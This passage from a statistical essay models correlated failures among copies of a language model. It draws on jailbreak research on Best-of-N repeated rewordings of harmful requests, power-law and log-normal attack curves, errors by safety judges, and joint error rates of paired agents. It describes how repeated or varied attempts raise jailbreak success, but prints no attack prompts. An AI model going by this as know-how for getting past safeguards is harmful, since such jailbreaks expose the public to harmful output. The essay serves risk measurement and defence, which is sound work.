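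Exchangeability therefore already guarantees that copies fail independently given some number q. The substantial claim is that q depends only on a cause we can name, such as the request. Conditional independence alone is a weak claim. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that for any joint distribution of yes-or-no outcomes, exchangeable or not, there is a hidden cause that makes the outcomes independent once we know it. The complete list of outcomes is one such cause, because knowing it leaves nothing to chance. For m outcomes, this hidden cause may need as many as 2ᵐ values, one for each pattern of failures. Exchangeability lets us replace it with a single number per cluster.

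### Identical prompts at temperature zero

Sending every copy the same prompt tests whether anything besides the request links their answers. The result is easiest to interpret at temperature zero, where every copy should write the same text and the failure probability q should be 0 or 1 for every request. The copies' outcomes would then be trivially independent given the request, because a certain outcome is independent of everything else.

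*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that copies do not behave this way in practice. The lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

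The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from there.

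The company then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42 seconds, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on this work.

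The variation between the 80 texts therefore came from the load on the server, which is a shared cause. Copies that answer in the same batch face the same batch size, so their answers might agree more often than those of copies that answer hours apart. If so, their failures are independent only if we condition on the load as well as the request.

It is unclear how much the rounding differences caused by server load affect failures, since two biographies of Feynman can differ in wording and both be correct. Server load is most likely to matter for requests where a refusal and a harmful answer are almost equally likely. At higher temperatures, each copy's own random draws probably have a much larger effect than the rounding differences, unless the server gives several copies the same seed. Copies that read one another's messages are a more serious exception, because one copy's failure can then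 cause another's.

### Why one yes-or-no outcome cannot test the multiplier

The remaining claim is that the shared cause multiplies a hazard. If each copy answers once and we record only whether it fails, this claim can be contradicted only by evidence that every copy is certain to fail on some requests.

To see why, take any mixing distribution that gives no probability to q = 1. Pick any positive number H as the baseline cumulative hazard, and define

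Z = −ln(1 − q)/H

Since q is less than 1, Z is finite, and it is never negative. In a cluster with this value of Z, the frailty model says that a copy fails with probability

1 − exp(−ZH) = 1 − (1 − q) = q

Copies are independent conditional on Z, just as they are conditional on q, so the two descriptions assign the same probability to every pattern of failures. Any such mixing distribution is therefore a shared-frailty model in different notation. The only change needed is to let Z equal zero for requests on which no copy ever fails.

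In the earlier invented case, one request in 10 is risky, and copies fail on it 10% of the time. With H = 1, this becomes a frailty model in which Z is 0.105 for a tenth of requests and 0 for the rest. The case where every copy fails on a rare request can't be written this way, because Z would have to be infinite. Such requests need to be modeled separately as common shocks.

If a gamma distribution for Z predicts the wrong number of double failures, we can reject the gamma distribution. But some other distribution for Z will fit, so the wrong prediction isn't evidence against the assumption that Z multiplies the hazard.

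Repeating the same request does not show whether Z multiplies the hazard either. If q stays constant, N fresh copies all avoid failure with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, which equals exp(−ZHN). The cumulative hazard is therefore proportional to the number of attempts, as a survival model would predict, but any independent attempts with constant q would produce the same pattern. We can still use repeated attempts to estimate how Z is distributed across requests.

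### Testing the multiplier across conditions

The premise can be tested by giving copies the same requests under at least two conditions, such as two system prompts, two amounts of persuasive text or two stages of a long conversation. If it holds, each request keeps its own Z while the baseline changes from H to rH. A copy that avoids failure on a request with probability 1 − q under the first condition then does so with probability (1 − q)ʳ under the second, and r must be the same for every request.

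Suppose copies fail on one request 10% of the time and on another 50% of the time, both under the same system prompt. A second system prompt doubles the hazard, so r = 2. The failure rates must then become

1 − 0.9² = 19% and 1 − 0.5² = 75%

These are also the chances of at least one failure if two copies face each request under the original prompt.

In a real test we would not know r beforehand. We could estimate it from the request whose failure rate rose from 10% to 19%, and then predict the rate for the other. The prediction depends on the model. *A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction* (Bonetti, Ratti and Hofvind, 2026) compares two models for repeated yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether women in the Oslo region attended breast cancer screening. In the frailty model, each woman's probability of attending is raised to the power Z. In the standard logistic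 alternative, her unobserved characteristics multiply the odds (the probability of attending divided by the probability of not attending).

The table applies both ideas to copies. One can raise the probability of avoiding failure to a power, as in the hazard model, or raise the probability of failure to a power.

| What the second system prompt does to every request | First request | Second request |
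|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor | 10% → 19% | 50% → 75% |
| Multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor | 10% → 19% | 50% → 68% |
| Raises the probability of failure to a fixed power | 10% → 19% | 50% → 61% |

Telling these apart takes many attempts. With 1,000 copies for each combination of request and prompt, the difference between the predicted and observed rates for the second request has a standard error of about 5 percentage points under the hazard model, which is too large to separate 75% from 68% reliably. With 10,000 copies, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. A developer can easily run that many copies, whereas a medical researcher could never expose one patient to the same risk 10,000 times.

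A test with many requests would be more informative. Under the hazard model, ln(−ln(1 − q)) equals ln Z + ln H, so changing the prompt should shift this quantity by the same amount, ln r, for every request. If r = 2, the shift is 0.69. Requests that shift by clearly different amounts would count against the model.

Even if Z does not multiply a hazard, one number per request may still be enough, as long as a higher number means a higher risk under every condition, so that the ranking of requests by failure rate stays the same. That ranking could easily change. For example, a system prompt that tells the model to be careful with medical questions might make the riskiest medical request safer than a coding request whose risk it leaves unchanged. Eckhardt and Lee objected to an earlier model on similar grounds, doubting that one correlation coefficient could capture dependence that varies with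 the input. Their model gives each input its own number but does not specify how these numbers change with conditions.

The closest evidence on proportional hazards comes from a study of conversations. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested nine models that had answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages meant to change their answer. A conversation counted as failed at the first wrong answer. Li and colleagues fitted a Cox model, a survival model in which each measured feature multiplies the hazard by a constant factor, and then checked whether those factors stayed constant from turn to turn.

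The factor for an abrupt change of content between consecutive user messages did not stay constant. The check found no such problem for message length or for most indicators of subject and difficulty. This mildly supports a request-level frailty, because subject and difficulty belong to the question as a whole, as Z would. But the check covered only measured features, while Z represents what remains unmeasured.

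An omitted frailty can also make a factor's constant effect on risk look as if it varies over time. Conversations with a high Z tend to fail early, especially if they are already at high risk for other reasons. The surviving high-risk conversations therefore increasingly have a low Z, so the gap between high-risk and low-risk groups appears to shrink.

Li and colleagues also found that conversations whose content had drifted further in total were less likely to fail at the next turn. They suggest that models adapt to gradual change, but the same selection might explain the finding, since a conversation still on track after several abrupt shifts may never have been very risky. A statistical model with an explicit frailty for each question would help separate these explanations.

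### Counting clusters

The premise that many clusters are available is plausible for requests, since a developer can test as many as it can write or collect. But the distribution of Z depends on which requests are tested. Eckhardt and Lee average over a usage distribution, which gives the probability of each input in actual use. Prompts written by safety testers will have a different distribution of Z from a day of ordinary traffic, and a determined attacker's requests will have a different one again.

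The number of independent requests may also be smaller than the total. Bonetti and colleagues assume that clusters are independent, which is reasonable when each cluster is a different woman. But when each cluster is a request, a thousand rewordings of one request for a dangerous recipe may all exploit the same weakness, and so provide little more information about the spread of Z than a single request does.

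Clusters are harder to learn about when fewer of them occur. If the clusters are requests, a developer needs to sample about 3,000 independent ones, which is manageable, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of a kind that makes up one in 1,000. If the clusters are days, a full year has only a 31% chance of including a day of a one-in-1,000 kind, even if the days are independent. New versions of a model are even rarer than days.

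When the shared frailty is the model's weights, all copies belong to one cluster, however many copies or requests are added. Jo and colleagues show how having only one cluster can hide a shared weakness. They measured how much 72 language models agreed on 14,042 multiple-choice questions beyond what question difficulty would explain. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models showed hardly any excess agreement, but the estimated correlation among them rose when they added other companies' models. The first analysis had counted the OpenAI models' shared mistakes as question difficulty.

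Copies of one model are the extreme case, since any weakness in the weights will look like a difficult request. Predictions of how often those copies fail together are unaffected, because they depend only on q. But the distinction matters if a developer wants to know whether replacing half of the copies with a different model would help. That depends on whether the same requests are difficult for the other model, which only tests of that model can show.

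## What repeated jailbreak attempts reveal about the frailty

Estimating how the frailty varies between requests takes many attempts on each of many requests. Jailbreak research has produced such data since 2024, because one simple way to attack a model is to keep asking. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 159 harmful requests, trying up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each and stopping at the first harmful answer. Asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests. The share rose to 41% with up to 100 altered attempts per request, and to 78% with up to 10,000.

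Those models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve, which depends on the frailty distribution.

### The attack curve as a Laplace transform

The attack failure rate at N is the share of harmful requests for which all N attempts fail to obtain a harmful answer. The copies survive when every attempt fails, so this rate is their survival probability, with the number of attempts in place of time.

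Let p be the probability that one attempt on a given request succeeds. This is the request's difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. If attempts on the same request are independent, averaging over requests gives

attack failure rate at N = E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

With R = −ln(1 − p), the formula becomes

E[(1 − p)ᴺ] = E[exp(−NR)]

which is the Laplace transform of R at the point N. R is the request's frailty if each attempt adds 1 to the baseline cumulative hazard. When p is small the two are almost equal (p = 1% gives R = 0.01005). An attack curve therefore measures the generator ψ directly, at the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

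The dependence is strong for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 100 attempts, 59% of the requests had not produced a harmful answer, and 22% still had not after 10,000. If 100 copies each face 100 attempts on the same request, they face 10,000 attempts in total, so none of them gives a harmful answer on 22% of requests. If the copies failed independently, the probability of this would be 0.59¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. This comparison doesn't assume any particular form for the frailty distribution.

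### Same prompt or same request

Hughes and colleagues altered the wording at every attempt, whereas a thousand copies might all receive the same text. Their attempts are therefore equivalent to copies whose users make the same request in different words. To represent copies that all receive one prompt, the model would have to answer that exact prompt repeatedly.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured both kinds of repetition. The main experiment used 100 random variants of each of 400 harmful requests and collected 300 answers to every variant from each of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for a total of 12 million answers per model.

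On a typical request, an attempt on the 3B model succeeds about 4.9% of the time, averaged over variants, but some variants work much better than others. Under the distribution that Biroli fits to such a request, once one copy has failed on a variant, a second copy has a 15% chance of failing if it receives the same variant and a 4.9% chance if it receives a new one. The chance that none of 100 copies fails is 34% if they all receive the same variant and 0.7% if each receives its own.

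Biroli proves the general result that, for any request, M answers to a single variant are at least as likely to all be safe as M answers to M different variants. The gap grows with the variance of the success rate between variants. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect across inputs of varying difficulty, whereas here it occurs across variants of a single request.

Results from larger models are consistent with this. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, though a typical variant worked far less often. On GPT-4o, 500 altered attempts per request got harmful answers to 56% of requests, 22 times the share from 500 unaltered repeats.

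Most published attack curves come from repeated attempts that vary the wording of a request. They therefore measure the request's frailty averaged over its wordings, and they underestimate how strongly failures are correlated across copies that receive identical text.

### Power laws and the Beta distribution

Hughes and colleagues found that −ln(success rate) was roughly proportional to N^(−k), where N is the number of attempts per request. The exponent k was similar for many of the models, but the constant of proportionality varied widely. Once most requests have produced a harmful answer, −ln(success rate) is close to the attack failure rate, which therefore also follows a power law. With k = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts then halves the number of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer. Power laws fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rate,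 at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

The power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that a single request holds, (1 − p)ᴺ, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the spread of p. After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have produced a harmful answer, and the survivors are mostly those with smaller p. The curve therefore depends on how many requests have p close to zero. If the density of p near zero is C·p^(k−1), then for large N

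E[(1 − p)ᴺ] ≈ ∫ exp(−Np)·C·p^(k−1) dp = C·Γ(k)·N^(−k)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in N requires a density of this form. They checked that individual requests do behave exponentially, using the earlier jailbreak data and a separate set of 128 mathematics problems. One model, Llama 3 8B, had not followed a power law in the earlier study. It had given a harmful answer to every request within the permitted attempts, so the test set contained no requests hard enough to produce the slow tail.

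A gamma frailty has a density near zero of the required form, with k = 1/θ, so the Clayton copula predicts a power law. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a close relative. They assume that p has a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1). The attack failure rate is then exactly

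Γ(a + b)·Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b)·Γ(a + b + N)]

which for large N is approximately proportional to N^(−a). When a = 1, this simplifies to 1/(1 + N/b), the Clayton generator with θ = 1. For other values of a, the match with a gamma frailty is close as long as p is usually small.

Feng and colleagues tested three automated attacks on two models, using the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, and used two judges (classifiers that label each answer harmful or not). The table gives their results for GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges. The middle columns are calculated from the fitted Beta distributions, and the last column was measured directly.

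| Attack | a | b | One attempt succeeds | Second attempt succeeds, given that the first has | At least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| B | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 39% | 93% |
| C | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 34% | 99.97% |

Attack A has the highest success rate on a single attempt and the lowest after 1,000 attempts. Its successes are concentrated on requests where it nearly always works, so further attempts mostly succeed on requests where it has already succeeded. Attack B overtakes it after about 15 attempts per request. If the frailty were exactly gamma, Kendall's tau would be 0.76, 0.57 and 0.34 for these values of a.

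To test their forecasts, Feng and colleagues used only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error over the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points on average. This baseline treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

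Good forecasts don't establish that the distribution is right. In tests of fit, the Beta distribution passed in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three to borderline results or to too many requests with p near 0 or 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of the second problem in *Depth, Not Breadth*. Some of their requests produced harmful answers on nearly every attempt, while a long tail did so rarely, and a single Beta distribution cannot represent that. Even with an extra group of unbreakable requests, their fit gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67.0%. Part of the gap may be due to their fitting method, matching averages, which is cruder than the one Feng and colleagues used.

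Under a plain Beta or gamma distribution, every request eventually produces a harmful answer. With the extra group, a share π of requests has p = 0, and the attack failure rate levels off at π. It is not clear from current data whether such requests exist. Under Biroli's strictest labels, between 39 and 43 of the 400 requests produced no harmful answer in 10,000 variants, but that is compatible with any p up to about 0.03%.

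### An exponent that drifts

Biroli disputes the power law itself. In a second run, each of the 400 requests received 10,000 variants, with one answer per variant. Biroli then measured the local exponent, which is the slope of the curve at a given number of variants when both axes are logarithmic. A power law has the same exponent everywhere, but on the 7B model the exponent rose with the number of variants. With the HarmBench classifier, a strict judge, it was 0.13 at 30 variants, 0.37 at 300 and 0.65 at 3,000. With Granite Guardian, a more lenient judge, it was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.89.

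Each candidate distribution for the frailty predicts a different pattern for the exponent.

| Frailty across requests | Attack failure rate at large N | Local exponent as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (Clayton copula) | Proportional to N^(−1/θ) | Levels off at 1/θ |
| Positive stable (Gumbel copula) | exp(−cN^α) | Grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in N |
| Log-normal | Falls faster than any power of N | Grows by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in N |
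| A share π of requests has zero frailty | Levels off at π | Falls to zero |

The measured exponent shows no sign of levelling off. Under the HarmBench classifier, it rose by 0.24 over the first tenfold increase and by 0.28 over the next. Under Granite Guardian, it rose by 0.30 and then by 0.26. The HarmBench exponent grew by a factor of 2.8 and then by a factor of only 1.8. This pattern fits a log-normal frailty much better than a gamma or positive stable one.

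Biroli's theory predicts a log-normal frailty. The theory, which is based partly on the physics of glasses, gives each request a barrier, and the success probability p falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If barrier heights are roughly normally distributed across requests, then p is roughly log-normal, and so is R when p is small. The resulting copula is still Archimedean, but its generator has no simple formula.

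Biroli fitted the log-normal theory and the Beta distribution to up to 100 variants per request, then compared their predictions for up to 10,000 variants. The average error in the base-10 logarithm of the attack failure rate was 0.09 for the log-normal theory on both models. For the Beta distribution, it was 0.22 on the 3B model and 0.29 on the 7B model. An error of 0.09 means a typical prediction is off by a factor of 1.2, and an error of 0.29 means it is off by a factor of almost 2. The log-normal theory also did better when the HarmBench classifier was the judge and when both judges had to agree, with errors of 0.02 to 0.03 compared with 0.10 to 0.24 for the Beta distribution.

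The 3B result under Granite Guardian deserves less weight than the others. The two predictions separate there only after the attack failure rate has dropped below 0.1%, which is less than one request in 400. By then the curve mainly reflects the single hardest request in the set, and the probability that all attempts on that request fail decreases exponentially. Biroli argues that the small number of requests in the test also explains why some researchers have seen power laws turn into exponential curves at high N.

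These findings conflict less with those of Feng and colleagues than they seem to. A drifting exponent adds little error over a tenfold extrapolation, and their preferred forecast starts from the measured rate at 100 attempts. The evidence for the log-normal shape also comes mostly from two small models and one set of requests. Most of the variants were random disturbances that only someone with access to the model's internals could make, though the theory fitted a smaller test with altered text about equally well.

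### Two numbers per request

Biroli's theory describes each request by two numbers. The first, which we can call A, is a barrier that applies to every wording. The second, m, is the average height of an additional barrier W that varies at random from one wording to the next. At temperature T, an answer to a given wording is harmful with probability

p = exp(−A − W/T)

capped at 1. The best possible wording has W = 0 and succeeds with probability exp(−A). The average over wordings is exp(−A)/(1 + m/T). For a typical request on the 3B model, A is about 1.8 and m about 2.5, so the best wording succeeds 16% of the time and the average wording 4.7%.

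Two invented requests show why a single average is not enough. On the first, A = 0 and m = 20, so a few wordings nearly always work and most almost never do. On the second, every wording works 4.8% of the time. The averages are the same, so an attacker who changes the wording at every attempt would see identical curves. But if two copies receive the same wording and one fails, the other fails with probability 51% on the first request and 4.8% on the second.

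This is evidence against using a single frailty per request, at least when some copies share a wording and others share only the request. An Archimedean copula treats all pairs of copies alike, so it cannot make failures more strongly correlated between copies with identical prompts than between other copies. A nested model could do so by using one frailty for the request and another for each wording, as a medical study might use one for a village and another for each family in it. A single frailty per request is still enough if every copy receives the same prompt or every copy receives a different one.

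Biroli's temperature experiment also bears on whether the frailty multiplies a hazard. If it does, changing the temperature should scale every cluster's hazard by the same factor. According to the formula, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 on the 3B model reduces the success rate of one wording of a typical request from 10% to 6.1%, and that of another wording from 1% to 0.06%. The first hazard falls by about 40% and the second by 94%, so the multiplicative assumption fails badly when each cluster is a fixed prompt.

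It does better when each cluster is a request with varied wording. Halving the temperature then multiplies the average success rate by (1 + m)/(1 + 2m). This factor is nearly constant for the middle two-thirds of requests on the 3B model, ranging from about 0.56 to 0.62.

These figures follow from Biroli's formula. Biroli checked it at four new temperatures on 100 requests, and its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler rule that raises each success probability to a fixed power. Biroli did not test a constant hazard multiplier directly.

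### Judge errors that all copies share

All these curves depend on automated judges, whose errors are correlated across copies. If a judge labels a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, it will do so for every copy that gives such an answer, and the error will look like a weakness the copies share.

Biroli labelled 500 of the 3B model's answers by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for answers that both flagged. But the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, while Granite Guardian caught 85%.

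False alarms distort the results most where p is small, and that part of the distribution shapes the attack curve. If a model never gives a harmful answer to some request, but the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of its answers, the request has a 95% chance of appearing broken after 1,000 attempts. On the 20 hardest requests for the 3B model, a human reader confirmed as harmful just 2 of 97 answers that only Granite Guardian had flagged. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers to these requests, so the curve for them mostly measures the judge's errors.

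Judges also miss harmful answers. Biroli found 3 harmful answers in a sample of 96 that both judges had passed. If that rate held for all 3.8 million answers that both judges passed, they would have missed about four harmful answers for every one that either judge caught. A sample of 96 is too small for a firm estimate, however.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. Llama 2 7B was given 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with the same wording every time. A judge that only looked for standard refusal phrases counted a success on every request, while a language model that graded the content of the answers counted successes on half of them.

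Checking by hand can introduce the opposite error. In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, an attack stopped as soon as the judge flagged an answer. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though further attempts might have succeeded. Some of their curves levelled off for this reason, and this could easily be mistaken for evidence of a group of requests with zero frailty.

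The comparison between shapes is more reliable than the levels. The log-normal theory outperformed the Beta distribution under all three sets of labels, but the typical barrier changed so much with the judge that it cannot be used to measure real harm.

### What the curves leave out

An attacker needs only one success, so attack curves depend on requests with p near 0. The probability that all n copies fail is E[pⁿ], which depends on requests with p near 1. Knowing the distribution of p near one end gives little information about it near the other.

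Suppose the same 5% of requests have p = 0.9 in one case and p = 1 in another. The attack failure rates differ by 0.5 percentage points at N = 1, by 0.05 points at N = 2, and by practically nothing after that. The chance that 1,000 copies all fail is around 10⁻⁴⁷ in the first case and 5% in the second.

In principle, a perfectly measured attack curve would determine E[pⁿ], the probability that all n copies fail together. For two copies, E[p²] equals 1 minus twice the attack failure rate after one attempt, plus the attack failure rate after two. For n copies there is a similar sum with alternating signs, but its coefficients grow very quickly. For ten copies their sizes add up to 1,024, so errors of 0.1 percentage points in the curve could add up to an error of about 100 points in the result. For a thousand copies, even minuscule measurement errors would make the result useless.

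Fitting a distribution avoids the sum but relies on the assumed form to connect the two ends of the distribution. Under the Beta fits for GPT-4.1-mini, the probability that all 1,000 attempts on a request succeed is about 1.2% for attack A and 0.00002% for attack B. The difference comes almost entirely from the parameter b, which controls the density near p = 1, but Feng and colleagues' best forecasts don't use b.

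Varying the wording makes the high end of the distribution even harder to see. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the highest success rate for any request was often only around 1% or 10%, because an average over wordings is high only if nearly all of them work. High success rates are more plausible with fixed prompts, and Zhang and colleagues used the same wording throughout for the requests they found to succeed on nearly every attempt.

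In Biroli's fit for another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cap at 1 applies to 6.8% of combinations of request and wording, which means that every copy would fail on them. The attack curve would reveal little about these combinations, because removing the cap changes the predicted success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points at any number of variants. Biroli therefore leaves the cap out of the calculations. The 6.8% is weak evidence that such combinations exist, since it depends on the theory's assumed form and on Granite Guardian's labels.

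A judge can also make it look as if many copies failed together. In a subset of 30 requests on the 3B model, about 1% of variants put the model into an unusual internal state. Granite Guardian flagged 65% of the answers to these variants, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.4%. If a thousand copies had received one of these variants, Granite Guardian would have counted about 650 failures and the HarmBench classifier about four.

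## How often two copies of one model make the same error

Attack curves give little information about requests on which nearly every copy fails. Running two copies on the same tasks and counting how often both fail measures joint failure more directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for ordinary task errors and found that both copies failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed.

### 18,000 missions for two agents

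Each mission was a small retail or financial task, such as totalling an order, applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist. Six programs generated the missions, and fixed code marked the answers, so no judge model could add its own errors. The first agent, always the mid-sized open-weight model Mistral Small 24B, did its part of the mission and handed its output to a second agent. The second agent was another copy of the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) or a model from a different vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each of the three pairings had 6,000 missions. All agents ran at temperature 0.2, with answers limited to 160 tokens.

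The researchers preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in their own code repository before they collected the data. This is a weaker guarantee than using an outside registry.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Log odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 6.66 (6.38 to 7.00) |
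| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 4.88 (4.64 to 5.15) |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 4.67 (4.50 to 4.86) |

At least one of two copies of Mistral Small failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. The second copy failed 92% of the time when the first failed, and 1.4% of the time when the first succeeded. Its odds of failing were 2,177 to 189 in the first case and 52 to 3,582 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 784 after a small standard correction, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 6.66. Independent failures would give a log odds ratio of 0.

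Failures were strongly linked in all three versions, most strongly between copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that dependence would fall if the second agent was a different model, and fall further if that model came from a different vendor. Changing the model reduced dependence in all three arrangements of agents. The extra drop from changing the vendor was unreliable, and they report it as a null result. In the main experiment it was 0.21 on the log odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55.

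In the other two arrangements, the vendor difference was about 0.5, and only one of the intervals excluded zero. The average of all three, weighted toward the more precise ones, is about 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. This is weak evidence of a small vendor effect. But the experiment used only one substitute model from each vendor, so the difference could just as well be specific to Ministral and Gemma.

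### Agents that never see each other's work

A handoff can link failures without any shared weakness, because a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. So Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested pairs of agents working in parallel, where each agent received the mission separately and never saw the other's output. The log odds ratio for these parallel pairs was 2.92 when the agents came from different vendors. It was 2.13 higher for the same-model pair, which puts it at about 5.0.

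In the third arrangement, three agents each attempted the mission and fixed code took the majority result. Only one agent changed between versions, while the other two were always copies of Mistral Small. This unchanged pair served as a control. If the missions had been harder in one version, or the provider's servers had behaved differently, the dependence between these two copies would probably have shifted too. Their log odds ratio was 5.07, 5.23 and 5.32 in the three versions. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the versions on five measures of dependence, and none of the 15 comparisons showed a significant difference.

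In the version with three copies of Mistral Small, the reported statistics imply that both members of the control pair failed on 459 of 1,281 missions, exactly one failed on 91, and neither failed on 731. If one copy failed, the other failed 91% of the time, compared with about 95% in the handoff experiment. The odds ratio was 159 instead of 784, so the handoff probably added to the dependence, but the dependence was still strong without it.

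These counts also show how much missions differ. Let q be the probability that a copy fails on a given mission, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If copies fail independently given the mission, exactly one of two copies fails with probability 2q(1 − q). If q were 39.4% on every mission, exactly one copy would fail on 48% of missions. Exactly one failed on only 7%, so q must be close to 0 or close to 1 on most missions.

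The low temperature probably contributed to this. In the earlier example of two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 88% at temperature 1 but 99.995% at temperature 0.2. Copies running at higher temperatures might agree much less often.

### Why overlap and the phi coefficient can mislead

The 90% figure is an overlap, the number of missions that both agents failed divided by the number that at least one failed. Another common measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes. If the agents' marginal failure rates are p₁ and p₂, then

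φ = [P(both fail) − p₁p₂] / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Mistral Small appeared less closely linked to Ministral than to Gemma on both measures. The overlap was 74% with Ministral and 79% with Gemma, and φ was 0.75 and 0.82, respectively. Taken at face value, this would mean that switching vendors increases correlated failure.

This is because Ministral is the weaker model. It failed on 50.8% of missions, while Mistral Small failed on 39.3%. Even if Ministral had failed on every mission that Mistral Small failed, the overlap would have been only 77% (39.3/50.8) and φ only 0.79. These are the highest possible values, and the measured ones are close to them. Gemma's failure rate was similar to its partner's, so the highest possible values for that pair were 97% and 0.98.

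The problem is worse when the failure rates differ by a larger factor. In a smaller test, Grok 4.5 handed its work to Mistral Small. Grok failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, and Mistral Small failed on all 33 and on 80 others. The overlap was therefore just 29%, but the log odds ratio was 7.31, higher than for two copies of Mistral Small.

The log odds ratio has no such ceiling, so it is better for comparing pairs with unequal failure rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues still warn against comparing the Grok figure with the others, because the failure rates are so different and the estimate depends on the correction for an empty cell. They switched to the log odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had planned to use, a version of Kendall's tau, also showed significantly more dependence between copies than between agents from different vendors.

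For copies doing the same job, the marginal failure rates are equal and the ceilings no longer apply. If the copies fail independently given the mission, φ equals Var(q)/[p(1 − p)], where p is their common failure rate. This is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between missions. For the control pair, φ is 0.85, so the remaining 15% comes from the randomness of individual copies.

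### Repeated answers from one model, and answers from different models

In the project behind the earlier test of 67 models, errors in separate answers from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for errors across six different models. The six models were chosen to be about equally accurate, so unequal failure rates can't explain much of this gap. Combining three answers from different models gave an accuracy about 2.7 percentage points higher, on average, than combining three from the best model.

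The correlations of 0.80 and 0.42 date from before the project found serious errors in its marking. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the project's website, reports an audit of the mathematics questions that all 67 models had seemed to get wrong. It traced every one to an evaluation error. Such errors make models look more alike than they are, so both correlations should be treated as provisional.

A pass-or-fail score also hides whether two copies that fail give the same wrong answer. This matters if the copies check one another, because two different wrong answers at least reveal that something is wrong. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou separate these questions by writing the rate of shared wrong answers as a product:

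P(same wrong answer | at least one wrong) = P(both wrong | at least one wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

The first factor on the right is the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured. Tieman and Markou sampled five answers to every question from each of 38 models. This preserves variation within a model that would be lost if they kept only its most common answer. For example, a model that answers a question correctly three times and wrongly twice would count as correct if judged by its most common answer, even though six of the ten possible pairs among its five answers contain one error and one pair contains two.

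Tieman and Markou's main results concern pairs and groups of different models, although the same design would suit copies of one model. Five runs are enough to find questions that a model answers inconsistently, but they would miss most rare failures. If a copy fails on a question 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that all five answers are correct.

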